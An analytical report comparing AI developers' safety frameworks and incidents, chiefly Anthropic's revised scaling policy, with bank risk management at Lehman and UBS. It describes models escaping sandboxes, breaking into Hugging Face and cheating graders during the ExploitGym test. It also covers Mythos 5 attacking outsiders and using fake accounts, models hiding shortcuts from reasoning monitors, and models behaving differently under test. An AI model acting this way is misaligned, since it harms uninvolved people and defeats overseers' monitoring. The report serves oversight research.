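
| Part of the policy | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, unless competitors were careless | Removed, except for narrow commitments that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | ASLs for two levels beyond current models | Recommendations for the next level, addressed to the whole industry |
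| Protection against theft by governments | Part of ASL-4 | A recommendation only |
| Safeguards once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that the risks were acceptable | Removed |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting, yearly outside check of procedures | Required | Kept |
| Risk Reports | None | Added: an assessment of overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
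| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Added: public safety goals that are not binding |
| External review of Risk Reports | None | Added: compulsory only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information |

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, which Williams and Freund noted it did not explain.

The four revisions between April and July were smaller. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Another reduced access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports, which all staff with ordinary clearance had been entitled to read. Anthropic now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

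### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. Its rivals would carry on, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4.9%. If one developer pauses and the other four don't change, it falls to 3.9%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the others by more than about a quarter, to above 1.25%. That could happen if they depended heavily on the paused company's safety research or example. But the policy contains no estimate of this effect, and Anthropic concedes in it that the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen".

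The other argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company that declared a threshold crossed might have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. Banks had a similar incentive to report a low VaR.

This temptation is strongest when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic said it had responded to such doubts by adding safeguards. It was able to implement the ASL-3 safeguards, but the next ones might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting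 model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as "currently not possible".

Dropping the pause makes it easier to be honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it also removes most of the restraint. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It argues that no well-established organisation does this kind of review, although by the autumn of 2026 an outside group was doing something close to it.

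### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to act in certain competitive conditions. Two of the commitments concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
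- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments will rarely force a pause. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads does not apply if even one rival is close, and its promise to match other developers does not apply if even one of them is careless. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

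Other developers have used similar clauses. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than that competitor. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Both companies revise these documents, so the terms may have changed. Clauses like these let the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest, though OpenAI's conditions put some limit on how far.

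### The critics and a mixed verdict

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic board member preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and a limit that a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient doesn't protect against that kind of change of mind.

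Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI but giving their own views, were at first rather negative about the revised policy and became more positive. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a convincing public signal of danger, and that the danger will get less attention if Anthropic instead justifies a release in a Risk Report while stating that the risk is too high. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting.

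On the other hand, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause meant that it didn't have to. Keeping the promise and using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new information about models used inside the company, and pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

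Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the binding commitments had to be so modest. Williams and Freund themselves suggested promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability. They wrote that, as things stand, Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

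### Five definitions of one threshold

The AI research threshold is the most important one in the new policy because it determines when external review and the strongest competitor commitments apply. It is meant to show when AI has begun to speed up its own development so much that other dangers could arrive very quickly. Anthropic has repeatedly changed the threshold's definition.

| Date | Definition |
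|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and AI that can dramatically accelerate the growth of AI systems |
| February 2026 | One threshold: AI that can compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one |
| April 2026 | A new way of measuring it, which Anthropic called mostly a clarification but with "some substantive changes" |
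| July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI and likely to lead to further acceleration |

In the July version, doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, the threshold requires a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.

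The July revision also made clear that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from another cause. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved Anthropic's progress but AI tools doubled it again, the overall pace would stay the same and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a runaway one. The distinction is reasonable, but half of the company's progress would already come from AI, and its most important warning signal would not show it.

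### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Such estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice, but the policy's threshold falls between them.

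METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the published evidence suggested Anthropic already had.

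Other readers could not settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and its prospectus had to warn investors about risks. Zinner compared three versions of the warning:

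- **26 October:** Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, noted that Anthropic also said it might rewrite the policy.
- **10 November:** Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

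The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself had probably not met the threshold.

Anthropic acted cautiously by declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. The declaration also suggests that Anthropic was right about incentives, since it was willing to declare a threshold crossed once doing so no longer obliged it to stop. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

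Under version 3.4, once the threshold is met, Anthropic is to attempt ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It must also assess its models' alignment more systematically and publish the findings for external review. The Financial Times was probably referring to these plans when it reported, shortly before the listing, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarised that report without specifying which part.

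### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced several further steps, which he called "voluntary and unilateral" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The best documented is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, before Anthropic starts training its next generation of models. The current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. He could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

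News reports disagree on whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) added that the pause would last until the company had better internal systems for flagging harm, which suggests it was separate from the delay in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported a pause in release, but the only delay the article describes is in that model's training. Some of the coverage may therefore be loosely describing the decision to delay training.

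The policy did not require the delay. It would have done so if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, which is hard to claim with OpenAI and Google DeepMind so close. It would also have done so if Anthropic had strong evidence that every relevant competitor had contained its own catastrophic risk. Since April 2026 the policy had also stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that wording permits a pause without requiring one.

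Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. As an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. That is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for a general rule. None of these steps is in version 3.4, so Anthropic could reverse them without changing the policy, although Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

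Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

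### Comparing Anthropic with Lehman

At Lehman a few executives could raise a limit over the chief risk officer's objection. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. This procedure is stronger than Lehman's, but no regulator has a vote, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Because the chief executive and the officer propose changes jointly, outsiders may never learn of it if the officer wanted a stricter limit, as Lehman's chief risk officer did.

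Lehman's later increases came when the business had already reached or passed the limit. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels, which makes version 3.0 more like Lehman's first increase, although some models had already come close to the thresholds. The timing of two smaller changes is more concerning. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, it redefined the AI research threshold a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it.

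Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It argued, for instance, that people seeking weapons were more likely to get round a model's safeguards with a clever prompt than to obtain a stolen copy. These reasons may well be right, but the list of changes doesn't include what an outsider would want to know to judge them, which is whether the models would have met the old definition. Some revisions also tightened the policy. Version 2.0 introduced the AI research threshold, and the trust's power over external reviews was a new constraint.

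Anthropic has been far more open than Lehman, which told its supervisor that its limit was binding while exceeding that limit. Anthropic publishes its policy by the date it takes effect, and it announced the end of the pause commitment itself. But Williams and Freund found that many people had previously taken the pause to be binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision that the company had met the AI research threshold, so anyone who didn't read the amended prospectus could easily have missed it.

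The competitive argument is stronger for Anthropic than it was for Lehman in one respect. If Lehman had kept to its limits while its rivals grew, it would have earned less in the boom but been more likely to survive. An AI developer that stops alone is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else. But the argument also favours Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, the threshold measures progress towards the company's main commercial goal, so stopping there would conflict with that goal, much as Lehman's risk limit conflicted with the growth its executives wanted.

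Mowshowitz also concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks on its own, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, and a six-week delay is minor compared with the open-ended pause in the old policy. The episode does at least show that investors will sometimes tolerate a short delay.

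## Safety tests as measures of catastrophic risk

Anthropic no longer promises to pause, so it now justifies going ahead with a new model mainly through its Risk Reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophe from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging the safety research it is supposed to help with. In February Anthropic rated the same risk "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody has seen an AI model cause a catastrophe of this kind, so both ratings are inferences from tests, experiments and much smaller failures.

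### From test results to "low"

The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic sets out this argument more formally than its arguments about automated AI research and about chemical and biological weapons. The argument has eight claims.

Four of Anthropic's eight claims are about its models. Anthropic argues that they probably can't do much in secret, that the faults it knows about would cause little harm, and that a severe hidden fault affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It also expects little harm from severe faults that appear only in certain situations. Two more claims are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have a dangerous fault. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that faults somebody built in on purpose pose little risk.

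Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for the claim about severe hidden faults: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these particular models received, and direct tests of their behaviour. It thinks two of these make such a fault "unlikely", the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

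How much four passed safety checks show about a model depends on whether all four could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and each check would miss it half the time. If the checks miss it independently, a model that passes all four has about a 1.5% chance of having the fault. If they all miss it in the same cases, the chance is about 11%. Wrongly treating the checks as independent would be the same kind of mistake that analysts made in rating CDOs, when they assumed that mortgages would default independently.

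Anthropic lists four ways its assessment could be wrong. Models may be better at acting in secret than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. They may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Faults that appear only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These concerns are reasonable, but they are connected. A model that recognised tests could hide an ability, pass the behavioural tests and avoid the monitors, which would weaken several of the eight claims at once.

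Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards when a fault affects everything a model does, and considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. One probable reason is that developers often build monitors from their own models (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*), so the monitor may have the same fault as the model.

A safeguard can also fail to run while everyone believes it is running. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed this earlier. It then had to revise one of its chemical and biological ratings for the worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the report as a whole,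 because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment argument from outside Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning but not check the test results behind it.

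### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests for some dangerous behaviour and never sees it. The true failure rate could be zero, but the 95% upper bound is 0.3%, because a model that failed at that rate would still have a 5% chance of passing every test. If people used the model a million times a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

| Independent tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
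|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The amount of evidence that safety tests provide depends on how independent they are. If a developer writes 20 scenarios and makes 50 small variations of each, it has 1,000 tests, but a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the other 49 safely too. In the worst case, the 1,000 tests provide no more evidence than 20 independent ones.

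The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use, and for dangerous behaviour they often won't. A person who wants help with a weapon will keep trying different prompts until one works, and can then reuse it and share it with others. A failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary conversations may therefore be quite easy to find on purpose.

Most failures would not be catastrophes, which makes the arithmetic less alarming. But the developer then needs to know what share of failures would be catastrophic, and it has no data on that.

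A real example shows how much test conditions matter. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three cases from that search in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That is about one case per 47,000 transcripts, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including one. But all three cases came from tests built by a single outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they were offline.

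The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a different cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The models and tasks differed, so the two tests' rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer that had seen only the transcripts from the first test would have badly underestimated what happened in the second.

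### No losses to backtest against

Banks that used value-at-risk (VaR) also relied on data from ordinary days to estimate rare losses, but they could compare each day's loss with the previous day's VaR, about 250 times a year. The 29 days on which UBS's loss exceeded its VaR showed that its model was wrong, though too late to save the bank.

Nobody can backtest the claim that catastrophic risk is low, partly because "low" is not a number. If it meant a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of five years without one would be 95%. If the true risk were 10% a year, that chance would still be 59%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for the claim, and only a catastrophe could clearly refute it.

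Developers also can't keep using the same tests the way banks kept using the same profit figures. Models now do so well on Anthropic's best tests of AI research ability that the tests are no longer informative. According to ai.rud.is, this is one reason the company has lower confidence in that rating.

Smaller incidents are the closest thing AI developers have to VaR exceptions. A developer could predict how often its models will break out of a test environment, or how often a monitor will miss a breakout, and compare the prediction with what happens. This would test parts of the developer's safety argument but, as with VaR, the developer would learn little about how bad the worst case could be.

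It would also require developers to find the incidents promptly. A bank knew about an exception the next day. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, the first of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August it discovered a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which it already had, and found nothing else as serious.

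### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can behave differently because it is being tested. In banks, traders reacted to risk limits, but a mortgage bond could not react to being measured. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

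In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and differently otherwise. Only 4% of the results would then show how it behaves in real use. A developer with 1,000 clean tests would have only 40 informative ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%.

The worst case may be far from the truth, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure this more directly by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or even of whether the model behaved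 better or worse.

A model doesn't necessarily behave better when it believes it is being tested. In the AISI test, that belief seems to have made Mythos 5 more dangerous. The model tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in a simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

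That belief cannot fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, since otherwise a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

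Good results are just as hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

### A penalty that changed what a model admitted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to check it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning is an accurate record of what the model is doing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that made this record less accurate. Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

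Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the training had worked. Some banks had likewise lowered their reported VaR without lowering their risk. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and in this run the model could avoid the penalty by not writing about a shortcut, so this could have happened without any intent to deceive.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that developers must leave some undesirable reasoning unpenalised so that they can continue to see it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

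Anthropic instructs its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are in a test, and examines their internals for signs that they behave differently. A developer can also run the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test, and compare the results. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a company to check specific claims, starting with whether its monitors cover every internal use of its models. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI, where that claim had turned out to be false.

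### The test that led to an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most its models could do. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. Each was supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access.

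The agents left messages for one another on a shared service that supplied them with software, then exploited flaws in the service to get out to the internet. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke into parts of its systems, ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. OpenAI found that an internal research model, never intended for release, did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

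The test helped cause the attack. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded models for probing their environment when the expected tools didn't work.

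The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's version would also check how they had found the answer. The attack was therefore far better evidence of what the models could do than the scores, which no longer measured what OpenAI wanted to know.

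### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages through the shared service and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team observes both |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the service to move through the network | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run |
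| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No alert until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion, and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI starts to stop the tests, and links them to Hugging Face the next day |

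Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI eventually traced the attack to its models because of an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems.

OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop. It says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". At UBS, internal audit pointed out how quickly a AAA-rated CDO tranche could lose its protection, but nobody seems to have followed it up. In both cases somebody in the organisation had useful information, but it did not reach anyone who could both understand it and act on it.

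### Whether OpenAI had treated the test as safe

OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions the company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, only in a paragraph on governance. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal safety leaders, oversees the framework, assesses models' capabilities and safeguards, and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The report does not state whether the framework covered the ExploitGym runs, or whether anyone had assessed the research model under it before testing began. On 28 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) promised that a review under the framework would follow the investigation.

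OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it acknowledges that "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The tests also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the models its customers use. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym.

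OpenAI seems to have treated the test as dangerous but contained. It had built a sandbox, restricted network access and set up security alerts, and its first statement described the environment as "highly isolated". The agents got past these safeguards by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

UBS made a similar judgement about its super-senior tranches, which dropped out of its risk reports because it considered them hedged. A company that relies on a hedge or a sandbox has less reason to monitor what it protects against, so the company may be slow to notice if the protection fails.

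OpenAI's description of its tests also suggests a gap. The company runs them before releasing a model, to decide which safeguards the model will need. But it was never going to release the research model, and a decision about release would have come too late anyway. To test a model's full abilities, a developer has to remove some of the restraints, which makes the test one of the most dangerous things it does with the model.

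Other organisations had the same problem. Anthropic's four incidents also happened during cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its test, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Anthropic had not overlooked the risk altogether, since its August assessment lists the sandboxing and monitoring of tests among its safeguards. But its sandboxing did not ensure that an outside partner had disconnected the internet.

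### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. It now requires stronger isolation for risky work and is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

A monitor must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or training run. The most severe alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The expected pause may be the most useful change, because on 27 June the test continued after responders had found the problem.

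OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the estimate may be too favourable because, for its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. UBS similarly used the same past prices to choose the size of its hedges and to test whether they were large enough. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's builders had never seen.

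The new system also relies heavily on what models write down. In this incident the models wrote a great deal, including very explicit descriptions of their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. Google's training run suggests that a developer could lose that source of information by misplacing a single penalty during training.

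## Risk officers, auditors and boards inside AI companies

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test in which AI agents were moving through the company's network. A bank is supposed to have risk staff who are independent of its business lines and can overrule advice like that. Most AI developers' safety frameworks do not describe a role like this.

### What twelve frameworks promise

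*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 50% if it describes the practice decently but with important gaps, and 100% if the description is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

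The criteria come from a 2025 framework by Campos and co-authors, which adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under it, a developer first states the most risk it will accept, for example a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million of damage. It then sets pairs of thresholds, so that when a model's measured ability reaches one level, the measured strength of the safeguards must reach another. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the developer pauses. The people who assess the risk are separate from those who decide whether to go ahead, and auditors check both.

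Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A risk officer at one of these companies would therefore have no clear limit to enforce, just as risk officers at HBOS had none before November 2007.

The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest, at 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%.

| Practice | Developers scoring 0% | Highest score |
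|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 8 of 12 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 7 of 12 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Central risk function | 9 of 12 | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Oversight body besides the board | 10 of 12 | Anthropic, 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Developers may not yet know how to measure catastrophic risk well, but they could appoint an internal auditor now.

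These scores measure documents, and practice could be better or worse. Meta and Amazon scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks give auditors no role, but *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) found that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score deserves some caution.

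### Three lines of defence for an AI developer

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed applying the banks' three lines of defence to AI companies. The first line would be the people who build the models. A research lead would be responsible for the risks of a single project, and the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer would have ultimate responsibility. A chief risk officer would head the second line and report to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board. Internal auditors would form the third line and report to the board.

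Schuett argues that this would expose gaps in who covers which risk. OpenAI had such a gap in 2026. The leaders who handled the July outage did not connect it with the messages between agents that another team had seen in May. A central risk function that received both reports would have been more likely to connect them.

Three-quarters of the internal auditors in a large international survey said their organisation used the model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, though, and managers may simply feel safer after an audit.

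Schuett also concedes that results from other industries may not carry over to AI companies, which do more research and make products with broader risks. He thinks the effect depends mostly on how a company implements the three lines model. For instance, the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest equivalent to a chief risk officer at any of the twelve companies. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and makes sure that safety work has enough resources. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations.

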